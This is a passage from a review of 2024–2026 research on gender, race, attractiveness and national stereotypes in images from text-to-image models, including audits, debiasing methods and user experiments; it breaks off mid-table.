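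One of the researchers found some evidence against an error this big by checking 50 randomly chosen pictures and agreeing with DeepFace on 48. The error rate in the example would produce about eight disagreements on average, and two or fewer only about once in a hundred such checks. But only one person checked the labels, and 50 pictures spread over 20 jobs would include only about two or three nurses, so the hand-labelled audits are much stronger evidence about nurses.

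SDXL's apparent step backwards could come partly from poorer pictures that DeepFace misread. Gupta and Brown ran all four models at 512×512 pixels so that they would fit on a home graphics card. Version 1.5 and the edition of 2.1 they used were built for that size, but SDXL and 3 Medium were built for 1024×1024 and tend to make worse pictures below it. The researchers also used a setting that makes DeepFace return a gender even when it cannot find a face. Sufian and colleagues, who labelled pictures by eye, ranked SDXL first for gender balance among the five models they tested.

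DeepFace's accuracy seems to vary a lot between models, so its errors could change the order of the versions, which a constant error would not. The drop in the share of men from SDXL to 3 Medium is therefore uncertain. So is the rise in the share of white people, which is about five points over four versions and also relies on DeepFace's labels.

### Open models from 2025

Gupta and Brown's computer could not run any Stable Diffusion model newer than Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which came out in 2024. Vandewiele and colleagues tested three models from 2025 and three older ones. They asked each model for portraits of five kinds of hospital worker, sometimes adding "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral" before "portrait". The table gives the share of men, averaged over the five wordings, and each model's average distance from an even split, calculated as in the Stable Diffusion audit.

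| Model (release) | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Surgeon | Nurse | Distance from even, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL (July 2023) | 93% | 82% | 63% | 97% | 0% | 37 |
| FLUX.1-dev (August 2024) | 73% | 17% | 9% | 23% | 0% | 35 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (October 2024) | 92% | 85% | 67% | 92% | 0% | 37 |
| HiDream-I1-dev (April 2025) | 94% | 43% | 93% | 100% | 0% | 39 |
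| Qwen-Image (August 2025) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 0% | 49 |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 (September 2025) | 93% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 46 |

(For HiDream's cardiologists, the paper's summary gives 96%, but its own counts average 94%.)

The three models from 2025 are the furthest from an even split between men and women. Qwen-Image drew no women among 500 surgeons and 500 hospital directors. Six models from five developers and five jobs in one kind of workplace cannot establish a trend, and an even split is a debatable target for nurses. Still, the 2025 models were among the open models that users rated most highly in September 2025, and their pictures were better without showing more varied staff. *A Large Scale Analysis* similarly found that the larger models it tested were not noticeably less biased than the smaller ones.

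FLUX is the exception, because it depicted most surgeons and directors as women. That is further from the real workforce than a mild skew towards men would be, and the result depended on the prompt's wording. With "beautiful" in the prompt, 5% of its surgeons were men, compared with 67% with "corporate". The effect of "corporate" may explain why Sufian and colleagues, who asked the same model for "a corporate CEO", got women only 3% of the time. A researcher who tested only one prompt about leaders could have concluded either that FLUX favours women or that it almost excludes them.

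Sufian and colleagues found some improvement on race from SDXL to Stable Diffusion 3.5. White people made up 76–95% of the workers in SDXL's pictures, depending on the job, and 60–85% of those in the newer model's. Black people made up 27% of the lawyers in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures. The team made only 100 pictures per job, but nine people of different backgrounds labelled each one, and their labels are better evidence about race than DeepFace's.

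In most jobs, 95–99% of the people generated by Qwen-Image, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, instead looked East Asian, though 98% of its politicians looked white. It was the least varied of the five models, but an audit that measured only the share of white people would have rated it the least biased.

Wei and colleagues prompted eight open models, four Western and four Chinese, for "a photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing", and used FairFace to label 1,000 faces from each. Most of the models, including some of the Chinese ones, overrepresented white people compared with the world's population, and all of them overrepresented young adults. In six of the eight, more than 80% of the faces looked 20 to 39 years old.

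Counting each trait separately can hide who is missing, because a model could generate enough women, enough Black people and more than enough young people but hardly anyone who was all three. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces, about a quarter of what the researchers would expect from an unbiased generator.

The same study found that naming a mood in the prompt can change who appears. When the researchers inserted "sad", "angry", "fearful" or "disgusted" before "person", the models drew more men. "Sad" and "fearful" also made the faces whiter and older. None of these words refers to a group, so a user who asks for a sad person has no reason to expect a middle-aged white man.

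### What the study of 103 models measured

In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 open models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They found that general-purpose models had become "progressively less biased", but that models adapted for art or anime had become more biased.

The disagreement comes largely from different meanings of "bias". The researchers asked each model for pictures of 100 random objects, three times each. They scored whether each picture contained the requested object, whether it contained things the prompt had not mentioned, and whether the same few additions recurred. They did not count the people in the pictures. A model would get a worse score for drawing a tree when asked for an apple, but not for drawing only male doctors, because doctors were not part of the test.

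General-purpose models averaged −1.60 and anime models −1.15, where a lower score means less bias. The scores for art and anime models make sense because someone who adapts a model to draw one cartoon style or character wants it to do so whatever the prompt, and the test counts that as bias. Stable Diffusion improved from −1.64 in version 1.4 to −1.69 in 2.1 and −1.77 in 3.5 Large, although SDXL, released between the last two, scored −1.45.

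Vice and colleagues argue that social biases are one form of a broader tendency to favour some content over other content. These biases may share an origin, but the hospital pictures suggest that they need not shrink together. Qwen-Image ranked third among open models in a public vote on picture quality in September 2025, yet it had the most rigid gender split of the six. The study is good evidence that general-purpose models have become better at drawing what users ask for, but it cannot show whether they draw a wider range of people when users don't specify whom to draw.

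### Opposite defaults at Google and OpenAI

The audits so far cover models that anyone can download, but most people use a company's service. In January 2026 Balestri tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He used four phrases that most people would consider interchangeable, each followed by "photorealistic", and made 400 pictures per phrase with each system. The table shows the share of men.

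| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

Google's images showed mostly women for every phrase. OpenAI's showed men 70.6% of the time overall, but "someone" usually produced a woman, so the overall figure depends on which phrases were tested.

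Balestri also used DeepFace, so the same doubt applies, but the results limit how wrong it can have been. DeepFace labelled 93.7% of Google's pictures as women, which would be impossible if it had mistaken half the women in them for men. It labelled 72.5% of OpenAI's "someone" set as women, so it must have recognized at least roughly that share of the women in the set. Even if it missed 27.5% of the women in every OpenAI set, about 59% of the people in OpenAI's pictures would be men. Google's pictures therefore lean towards women and OpenAI's towards men, though OpenAI's lean may be smaller than reported.

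The two systems' results were similar on race. DeepFace labelled 95.9% of the people in Google's images and 96.9% of those in OpenAI's as white. It labelled no one in Google's 1,600 images as Black or Asian, and in OpenAI's it labelled 38 people as Black and six as Asian. Balestri suggests that Google's many women may come from an overcorrection meant to increase diversity, but that does not easily explain the absence of Black people. Two years after Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers, the images from Google's model, accessed through the company's developer interface, showed almost no racial variety.

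Balestri measured skin tone separately from race. His program located the face, masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, and used the brightest part of the background to correct for coloured light. It then grouped the remaining skin pixels by colour, averaged the largest groups, and matched the result to the nearest shade on three standard scales, including the six-step Fitzpatrick scale that Bloomberg had used.

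About 92% of OpenAI's pictures fell into the two lightest Fitzpatrick skin types. Google's were darker, especially for the prompt "a person", where 71% were type III or IV. Balestri thinks make-up explains part of this, because Google's model generated mostly women, often with blush and warm-toned cosmetics on the skin the program measured.

The skin measurements match the race labels poorly. Only about four of OpenAI's 1,600 pictures had skin of type IV or darker, yet DeepFace labelled 38 of the people as Black. For at least 34 of them, either the label was wrong or the colour correction made the skin look too light. Google's pictures had the opposite mismatch. About 15% had skin of type IV or darker, but only 4% of the people were labelled as anything other than white. The totals are so lopsided that white people were almost certainly a large majority in both systems' pictures, but the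 exact figures are too uncertain to justify their decimal places.

### 67% white or 97%?

In OpenAI's own test in March 2025, when a prompt asked GPT-4o for one person, 67% of the people were white and 19% were Black. In Balestri's audit of GPT Image 1.5 ten months later, the figures were 96.9% and 2.4%. OpenAI may have made its model less varied, but the tests also differed in their classifiers, their prompts and how requests reached the model.

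The classifier is the easiest of these to check, because Balestri published all 3,200 pictures. Anyone could relabel them with FairFace or by eye, perhaps starting with the 38 people labelled as Black. A different classifier is unlikely to close most of the gap. If 67% of the people in OpenAI's pictures were really white, DeepFace must have mislabelled about nine in ten of the others as white. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering* reports a test in which DeepFace identified race correctly 88% of the time. The faces in that test came from prompts that named a race, which probably made them easier to classify, but that difference is very unlikely to explain an error rate of nine in ten.

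The difference in prompts could explain much more. OpenAI asked for people in particular roles or moods, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", while Balestri's phrases specified only a human being. Naming a role can greatly change the race of the people a model draws. In Sufian and colleagues' audit, 75% of the caregivers drawn by Kandinsky 3.0, a Russian open model, were Black, while most of its other workers were white. If some of OpenAI's prompts had a similar effect, its average could show a fair amount of variety even though the model nearly always drew white people by default. Researchers can test this by giving one model both kinds of prompt, but they cannot repeat OpenAI's test exactly because OpenAI published only a few examples of its prompts.

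Results may also depend on how prompts reach the model. Balestri sent his through a programming interface on Microsoft's Azure service, whereas in ChatGPT the language model can rewrite a prompt first. With DALL·E 3, this rewriting might have a large effect. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that DALL·E 3 favoured women and drew only women as data scientists. They noticed during the experiment that OpenAI was changing their prompts, and suggested this as the cause. OpenAI's later test of DALL·E 3 found 86% men in pictures of one person. Hammad and Sowah's study was small and used different prompts from OpenAI's, but a change in the hidden instructions is a plausible reason for the reversal.

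Someone could test this explanation by sending the same few hundred prompts through ChatGPT and the developer interface in the same week and comparing the people who appear. Most academic audits use the developer interface because it is practical for thousands of requests, so a large difference would also mean that their results don't describe what ChatGPT's users see.

Researchers would need a separate test to determine whether the model itself became less varied, using the same prompts, classifier and interface for GPT-4o's generator and GPT Image 1.5. They can run this test only while OpenAI keeps both available.

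The similar gender figures do not help to choose between these explanations. OpenAI reported 79% men for GPT-4o and Balestri found 70.6% for GPT Image 1.5, but Balestri's figure would have been about 85% without the prompt "someone".

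## 2025 to 2026: How people are shown once the prompt names their group

A system that draws ten male chefs and ten female chefs gets the best possible entropy score for gender, even if every man is cooking and every woman is smiling at the camera. Prompt rewriting can leave the same difference in how men and women are shown. If a developer changes "a chef" to "a female chef" half the time, the numbers of men and women even out, but the image model still determines what the women are doing.

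To detect depiction bias, researchers have to name the group in the prompt and compare how the pictures show its members.

### Men work and women pose

*Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of pictures whose prompts differ only in the word "man" or "woman", such as "a realistic photograph of a man working as a chef". Both pictures in a pair started from the same random noise, so any difference between them came from that one word. The researchers made 50 test pairs for each of 20 jobs with each of four open models.

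The researchers instructed Gemini, a language model, to describe each person's activity, gaze, posture and equipment without mentioning gender. They built a list of recurring details from an earlier batch of these descriptions and fixed it before comparing men with women, so that they couldn't choose details that happened to show a gap.

In all four models, men were more often shown doing the job, while women were more often idle or posing for the camera. Men were also shown with more of the equipment, such as a firefighter's hose or a judge's gavel.

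The researchers scored how closely each person's activity, gaze, posture, framing and equipment matched how the same model usually drew women in other jobs. They averaged the difference between the woman's score and the man's, then divided by the spread of those differences to get an effect size. An effect size of 0 would mean the model showed women and men alike. It was 0.42 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, 0.61 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 0.56 for FLUX.1 and 0.83 for PixArt-Σ.

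If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, the woman had the more typically female depiction in about 66% of Stable Diffusion 2.0's pairs and 80% of PixArt-Σ's, compared with 50% by chance. Each model had its own list of details, so the higher figure for Stable Diffusion 3.5 does not prove that the newer version is worse.

Naming a job in the prompt produced the gap in activity. Plain portraits of "a man" or "a woman" showed neither of them working. The gap tended to be larger in jobs that employ few women, and this trend was statistically significant in three of the four models.

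Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and model. The average gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years, depending on the model, and in three models it was larger for higher-paid jobs. An automatic classifier estimated the ages, so part of the gap could be classifier error, but an error that was the same for all women would not produce the link with pay.

The pictures in the paper make the contrast look starker than it usually was, because the researchers chose the pair with the largest gap for each job. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, women were performing a task only 6 percentage points less often than men according to Gemini's answers, and 19 points less often according to those of a second language model, Claude. The direction was the same with both models, but the researchers didn't have people label the pictures, so the true size of the gap is uncertain.

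### Averaging the man and the woman

The researchers also proposed a remedy based on when the gap forms. In three of the models, the gap between the man's layout and the woman's reached 80% of its final size within about the first 12% of the steps.

Starting with the man's prompt and then switching to the woman's would keep his layout, but the early steps also determine much of the person's appearance. When the researchers tried this kind of switch with FLUX.1, only half of the pictures showed the gender requested in the second prompt.

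Their method avoids starting with either gender:

1. Start from random noise, as usual.
2. At each early step, make one prediction for "a man working as a chef" and another for "a woman working as a chef".
3. Average the two predictions and use the result to remove some of the noise.
4. After a set number of steps, switch to the prompt the user wrote and finish the picture.

The switch came after 6 of 28 steps in FLUX.1 and after 20 of 50 in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

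Averaging favours layouts that are fairly likely under both prompts. Suppose a model would show 80% of male chefs and 40% of female chefs cooking, and the rest posing. Averaging the predictions is roughly the same as multiplying each layout's two probabilities and taking the square root. That gives √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.57 for cooking and √(0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.35 for posing. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 62% cooking and 38% posing, whichever gender the user asked for.

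| Model | Effect size before | Effect size after | Reduction | Pictures showing the requested gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 93% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 97% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 79% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.14 | 83% | 100% |

The reductions of 79–97% somewhat overstate the improvement, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out in this score. For example, an older method, Fair Diffusion, cut the effect size for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 0.02, but partly by swapping the roles, so that in one pair the female janitor mopped while the man stood idle.

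Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also added up the sizes of the gaps linked to each job, ignoring their direction. By that measure, Fair Diffusion made Stable Diffusion 2.0 worse, and averaging left 28–42% of the gap across the four models. Some of the remaining gap is random variation, which keeps this measure from reaching zero.

As in the chef example, part of the improvement came from showing men at work less often. The share of pictures in which women performed a task rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and the share in which men did fell by 2 to 6 points.

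Details that form later changed less. The age gap shrank by 29–40%, and women wore slightly more jewellery than before. The method also changed the person's apparent skin tone in about half of the pairs, a serious side effect for a correction meant to make pictures fairer.

Adding an instruction to the prompt removed only 14–18% of the job-related gap. This suggests that prompt rewriting, which developers already use to vary who appears, does little to change how people are shown. Averaging increases computation by only about a fifth, but it requires access to the model's individual steps, so users of a commercial service cannot apply it. The researchers did not test any commercial systems.

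### Attractiveness and race

Naming a group can also change how attractive the people look, even if the prompt does not mention appearance. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested this with 27 systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI. Most prompts combined a race or nationality, a sex and one of eight jobs. The researchers compared the 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs of real people, using three programs that predict how attractive people would find a face.

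One of the three programs, SCUT, ranked white people as most attractive, while another, MEBeauty, ranked Koreans first. But all three ranked faces from prompts for Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian people at the bottom, with Nigerians last. On SCUT's five-point scale, white faces scored an average of 0.61 points higher than Black faces and 0.76 points higher than Nigerian faces.

An obvious objection is that the programs themselves could be biased. SCUT's training faces were all Asian or white, and the people who rated them were in China. The researchers ran several checks:

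- They scored photographs of real people with the same programs. SCUT's gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 in the photographs, compared with 0.61 in the generated pictures. MEBeauty's was 0.38 compared with 0.74, on its own scale.
- They compared generated faces with photographs of the same racial group, which removes any fixed penalty a program gives to Black faces. Generated white faces still gained more over white photographs than generated Black faces gained over Black ones.
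- They adjusted for perceived age, skin lightness, blur and dozens of other features, such as hair and make-up. SCUT's gap shrank by about a quarter and MEBeauty's barely changed. The third program's gap disappeared, but that program had also supplied most of the features used in the adjustment.

These checks make it unlikely that a simple scoring bias explains the whole gap. The researchers acknowledge that the checks cannot rule out a subtler bias, in which a program adds more to a white face's score than to a Black face's for the same smooth skin or flattering light.

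Newer models do not show a clear improvement. White faces outscored Nigerian faces by 0.74 SCUT points in OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and by 0.98 in GPT Image 2, while the gap shrank from 0.87 to 0.73 between Midjourney's versions 6 and 8. These changes could be due to chance, since there were perhaps a hundred pictures per group from each system. But between FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, White faces' lead over both Black and Nigerian faces more than doubled on both SCUT and MEBeauty.

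### Are generated faces becoming more ordinary?

Most systems drew people who looked more attractive than those in the photographs. The programs' scores suggest that this difference is shrinking at OpenAI and Midjourney. To check, Alvero and colleagues had 550 American adults rate 1,374 of the pictures from 1 to 7, and the ratings did not show the same decline.

| System | Lead over photographs, programs (standard deviations) | Lead over photographs, human raters (points) |
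|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Midjourney 6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney 7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney 8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| Nano Banana Pro | −0.52 | 0.37 |
| Nano Banana 2 | −0.01 | 0.62 |

The small drop for OpenAI is within the margin of error, but the rise for Midjourney between versions 6 and 8 is probably real. Human ratings are the better evidence because the question is how people see these faces. The programs were trained on real photographs and may not detect what makes newer generated faces appealing. Their scores matched the human ratings only moderately well, and SCUT narrowly failed the accuracy test the researchers had set in advance.

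Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in 2025, came closest to ordinary photographs of all the commercial systems that people rated. Even with this more ordinary look, its white faces still scored 0.52 SCUT points above its Black ones and 0.66 above its Nigerian ones.

### An experiment with job applicants

If generated people look unusually attractive, viewers may judge real people less favorably by comparison. Alvero and colleagues tested this by asking 570 American adults to rate applicants for a customer service job. Every participant saw the same real photographs of twelve applicants. These were mixed with eight other applicants, whose pictures depended on the participant's randomly assigned group. One group saw ordinary photographs of real people, another saw retouched versions of the same photographs, and the third saw AI-generated faces.

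Participants who saw the generated faces advanced 72.5% of the twelve real applicants to an interview, compared with 77.4% among those who saw ordinary photographs, a difference of about 0.6 applicants on average. They also rated the applicants 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness, on seven-point scales. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

The effects are small, and those for interviews and hireability only just reached statistical significance. The researchers also picked generated faces rated very attractive, averaging 5.75 out of 7. Even GPT Image 1.5, the system with the highest human ratings, averaged 5.16, so typical pictures might have a weaker effect.

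It is also unclear whether attractiveness was the cause. In a separate test, people usually recognized these faces as AI-generated, so the artificial look could have influenced the participants. The retouching did not resolve this, because it changed the faces much less than replacing them with generated ones did.

### Nationality and dress

The early audits found that naming a country in the prompt could change the house, car or apparent health a person was shown with, and Ghosh and Caliskan found that it could produce sexualized images of women. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such stereotypes persist when the prompt describes an ordinary activity. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate 25 pictures per prompt of people from 16 countries cooking, hiking, working,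 shopping for groceries and playing sports.

They then measured how similar each set was to the pictures the model made when the prompt asked for a person from the same country but named no activity. A high score means naming the activity changed the pictures little. The average was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, and 0.74 for 13 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The model showed Americans in aprons when they cooked and in polo shirts when they played golf. It showed Mexicans in sombreros for every activity. People from Papua New Guinea, which had the highest score at 0.88, were shirtless and wore face paint even at work.

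The scores cover the whole picture, so similar backgrounds as well as similar clothes could raise them. But the researchers also looked through the pictures and saw the same pattern in the clothing. They also found it within a rich country. When they asked for Americans wearing caps, the model drew caps, but for Indigenous Americans wearing caps it drew feathered headdresses.

### Stereotypes added by prompt rewriting

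Some national stereotypes enter the prompt before it reaches the image model. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected the rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. They requested 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", first with no country named and then in 31 combinations of place and language.

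When the prompt named the United States, the rewritten text stayed closest to the version that named no country. For Egypt, the systems added pyramids, sphinxes and hieroglyphs, and for Mexico, sombreros, mariachi bands and cactuses. They also stereotyped rich countries, adding snow, pines and birches to prompts about Finland even when the subject was advertising or politics.

Adding details about a place is reasonable, since a living room in Egypt should probably look different from one in Finland. The problem is that the same few details appeared whatever the subject. For Swiss and Nordic settings, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77–96% of the rewritten prompts.

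To test whether the rewriting changed the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and OpenAI's rewritten versions to two open models that don't rewrite prompts. Only the rewritten prompts made kangaroos typical of the Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones typical of the British ones. India was a partial exception because the models drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too. The main test covered only four English-speaking countries, but it is good evidence that the rewriting caused these additions.

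In the three commercial systems, though, fewer than half of the details that distinguished one country's pictures from another's were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts, so rewriting was not the only source of these differences.

Stereotyping also varies with the format and language of the request. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) reports that Nano Banana 2's bias score was 17.4 percentage points higher for storyboards than for photographs, and 27.5 points higher for comics. Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 2 generally showed the same pattern. Prompts in Korean also tended to produce more stereotypes than prompts in English. Most audits ask only for photographs in English, so they may underestimate stereotyping.

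Two older open models, SDXL and FLUX.1, scored almost zero on the same test, largely because they followed the instructions poorly. A low bias score can therefore mean that a model failed to draw the scene.

### Poverty and charity images

For *Going PLACES* (2026), people in the Global South tested image models with prompts about their own regions. The models often drew local streets, homes and workplaces as poor and dirty. A prompt about an Indian child playing at a construction site produced children working there. The testers could recognize mistakes that outsiders might accept as realistic, but their examples do not show how often such mistakes occur.

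*GeoDiv* (2026), which measured how much pictures of the same country vary, also found a strong socio-economic bias, but pictures of richer countries varied slightly less than those of poorer ones. Repeatedly showing a country as prosperous does less harm to its reputation, though, than repeatedly showing it as poor.

In PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025), the researcher Arsenii Alenichev says that charities are turning to AI-generated pictures of poverty because they are cheap and need no one's consent. He calls these images "poverty porn 2.0". A search for "poverty" on the stock-image site Freepik returned a page of only AI images. Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, said that customer demand was driving this and the platform was not responsible.

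Using a generated picture in an advertisement avoids showing a real child at a vulnerable moment. But a model prompted for poverty repeats the images it was trained on, while a photographer in the field can find things they didn't expect.

### Autistic people in older and newer models

*Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum* (Wodziński, Rządeczka and colleagues, 2025) compared older and newer models on the same 53 prompts about autism. Raters checked each picture for ten stereotypes. Some concerned the person, such as being white, male, a child or alone. Others were symbols, such as puzzle pieces, which many autistic people dislike because they suggest that something is missing.

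| Models compared | Stereotypes per picture, older | Stereotypes per picture, newer |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E, April 2024 and August 2025 | 2.91 | 3.53 |
| Midjourney 5.1 and 7 | 3.72 | 4.15 |
| SDXL and FLUX.1 Pro | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.6 and 3.5 | 3.92 | 2.74 |
| Two versions of DeepSeek's Janus | 3.36 | 3.28 |

(The paper elsewhere gives 4.15 as FLUX's average, which is probably a labelling mistake.)

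Wodziński and colleagues conclude that the newer versions did not differ significantly from the older ones. However, their own statistics show that Stable Diffusion made a medium-sized improvement that is very unlikely to be due to chance. DALL·E got slightly worse, but with five comparisons, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Being white or male is not specific to autism, so the raters also checked pictures from matching prompts that left out the word "autistic" or replaced autism with "neurotypicality". Those pictures contained far fewer of the ten stereotypes in every newer model, including Stable Diffusion 3.5.

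About three-quarters of the people in the autism pictures were male, which is close to the share among people with a diagnosis. The researchers do not think this justifies the imbalance, because they believe doctors overlook many autistic women. If they are right, a model that matches the diagnosis figures shows too few women.

When the researchers told the models to visualize autism without a puzzle, all of them except Janus still drew one.

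## 2025 to 2026: What users notice, prefer and do about it

Ordinary users also find that telling a model what to leave out often fails. In *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation* (de Groote and Riccio, 2026), ten artists from seven countries each chose a subject they expected Stable Diffusion 3 to stereotype or censor. They described the picture they had in mind, then wrote prompts while thinking aloud, with a limit of ten images. The website they used generated a new picture every time, so they could not keep a good scene and correct one detail.

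An artist from the games industry asked for "a female AI research expert" and got polished young white women who seemed to be posing for an advertisement. Adding "No white person", "No glasses" and "No pretty face" did not remove them. When the artist added "Japanese", it was dark outside the previously bright office, which the artist took as a reference to Japanese overwork. De Groote and Riccio call this a "secondary bias", because correcting one stereotype introduced another.

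A designer asked a text-to-image model for pictures of a woman who owned a café in Turin and looked tired after a long shift. The blonde women in the pictures still smiled and posed, while the Gambian and Latin American women looked serious and busy. The designer thought the model glamorized white women and showed the others as labourers, though the pictures of the others were closer to what the prompt had asked for.

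Rewording the prompt sometimes helped. One artist found that "kimono" produced cartoon-like pictures of a girl even with "realistic" in the prompt. Using "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" fixed that, but the artist thought the girl now looked Chinese or Vietnamese. Another artist wanted a gay man in a city and kept getting shirtless, muscular men, even after writing "fully clothed". The man finally appeared in clothes when the artist replaced the city with mountains in winter.

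One participant compared the work to "correcting a kid". Another, a Pakistani filmmaker, avoided naming a religious figure for fear of getting a caricature.

The study describes this labour but doesn't measure how much longer these requests took than ordinary ones. Each comparison also uses just a few pictures, which started from different random noise, so the dark office could be due to chance. Products that can edit an existing picture may need fewer attempts.

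### Letting a language model do the rewriting

In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do this work for the user. They gave 100 short prompts about nationalities ("a Bangladeshi person"), jobs ("a manager") and adjectives ("a beautiful person") to DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core. Each system made four pictures per prompt, so the three made 1,200 in total.

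GPT-4o scored the pictures by answering yes-or-no questions about whether they reinforced a negative stereotype. The list for jobs had nine questions, on topics including gender, race, age, clothing and background. The Social Stereotype Index is the share of questions answered yes, so a picture of a manager with three yes answers out of nine would score 0.33. GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts to reduce stereotypes, and the same systems drew new pictures.

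| Prompts | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 0.36 | 0.14 | 61% |
| Jobs | 0.35 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Adjectives | 0.37 | 0.18 | 51% |

GPT-4o rewrote the prompts and graded the results, which could make the method look more effective than it is. Two of the researchers checked 90 sets of pictures and agreed with GPT-4o's grades 88% of the time, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

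A bigger problem is that the index weights every question equally. A picture's score can fall because the background and clothes have changed, even if it shows the same kind of person. After the rewriting, dietitians were still all women, and "a musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, now on a concert stage instead of in a studio. In the pictures of jobs, gender stereotypes fell by about half, less than those about age or race. A developer could report a 69% improvement on this index while an audit that counted men and women found a much smaller improvement.

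The new pictures also lost detail that tied them to a place. The prompt "a Bangladeshi person" had often produced a market or a village, but the rewritten prompt described someone confident and smartly dressed in a city. Many of the new pictures showed several people, apparently to signal diversity, though the original prompt had specified one. For "a felon", the score fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the pictures no longer clearly showed a felon.

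Barve and colleagues then interviewed 17 people in the United States, who compared old and new pictures for nine prompts each. Despite the large drop in the score, their preferences were nearly even. They preferred the new pictures in 47% of the 153 comparisons and the old ones in 43%, and were undecided in the rest.

Participants often chose the pictures that felt more familiar or better suited to the prompt, and stereotyped details contributed to both impressions. One expected a photo of a French person to include narrow streets and a small café, or perhaps the Eiffel Tower. Familiar pictures are not necessarily accurate, however. Another participant, who was unsure what Bangladeshi people look like, had imagined one by thinking of Indian friends.

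### What people overlook

When Barve and colleagues asked participants to describe a picture before seeing it, the participants talked about the background, pose, expression and clothes, but rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity. One participant said that a set of light-skinned women matched their idea of "a beautiful person", then preferred a more varied set once they saw it. People may accept a skewed set of pictures because they have nothing to compare it with.

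Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, ran five experiments with 2,994 American adults on how people choose from the pictures a system offers. The more stereotyped pictures the options included, the more likely people were to pick one. According to a summary of the work, making people aware of the stereotypes led them to correct their choices only when they considered the stereotype harmful. A warning label would therefore do little about stereotypes that users think are harmless, whereas changing the options would affect everyone's choices.

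### Do the pictures change what viewers believe?

The experiment with job applicants found that generated faces could slightly lower people's ratings of real applicants. Two other research groups tested whether generated pictures change people's stereotypes.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four survey experiments in the United States. Participants looked at six generated faces, answered questions about each, and then estimated how common a trait was in real life. The researchers compared these estimates with those of people who had seen no pictures, 135 for each question.

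| What participants estimated | After stereotyped pictures | After varied pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US chefs, dietitians or journalists who are white | No significant change | Lower |
| Share of US accountants, mathematicians or tailors who are men | Higher | Lower |
| Share of Middle Eastern men with beards | Higher | Lower |
| Share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Higher | Lower |

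AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that the pictures were AI-generated and others that an artist had made them, and found no significant difference between the two groups. Labelling pictures as AI-generated may therefore not stop them from influencing people. However, the researchers chose their sample size to detect medium effects (0.5 standard deviations), so they may have missed smaller ones.

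The researchers count a lower estimate as less bias, which is reasonable if people's initial estimates are too high, but a lower estimate can also be further from the truth. Participants gave their estimates straight after seeing the pictures, so the experiments cannot show whether the change lasted.

Sim, Brigham and colleagues, in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, tested whether pictures could change how strongly people implicitly associate men with brilliance. In three studies, 1,881 American participants used what they thought was a new image generator. They chose prompts from a list and saw four pictures for each, but the researchers controlled how many showed men and how many showed women. One group saw only counter-stereotyped pictures of 12 jobs, such as female physicists and male nurses. A comparison group saw only objects, such as books and phones.

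Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. A positive score means the person sorted faster when "genius" shared a key with "he" than with "she", and the researchers treat this as implicit bias.

| Study | Participants, all groups | Bias after objects | Bias after counter-stereotyped pictures | Effect size of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
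| 1 | 833 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
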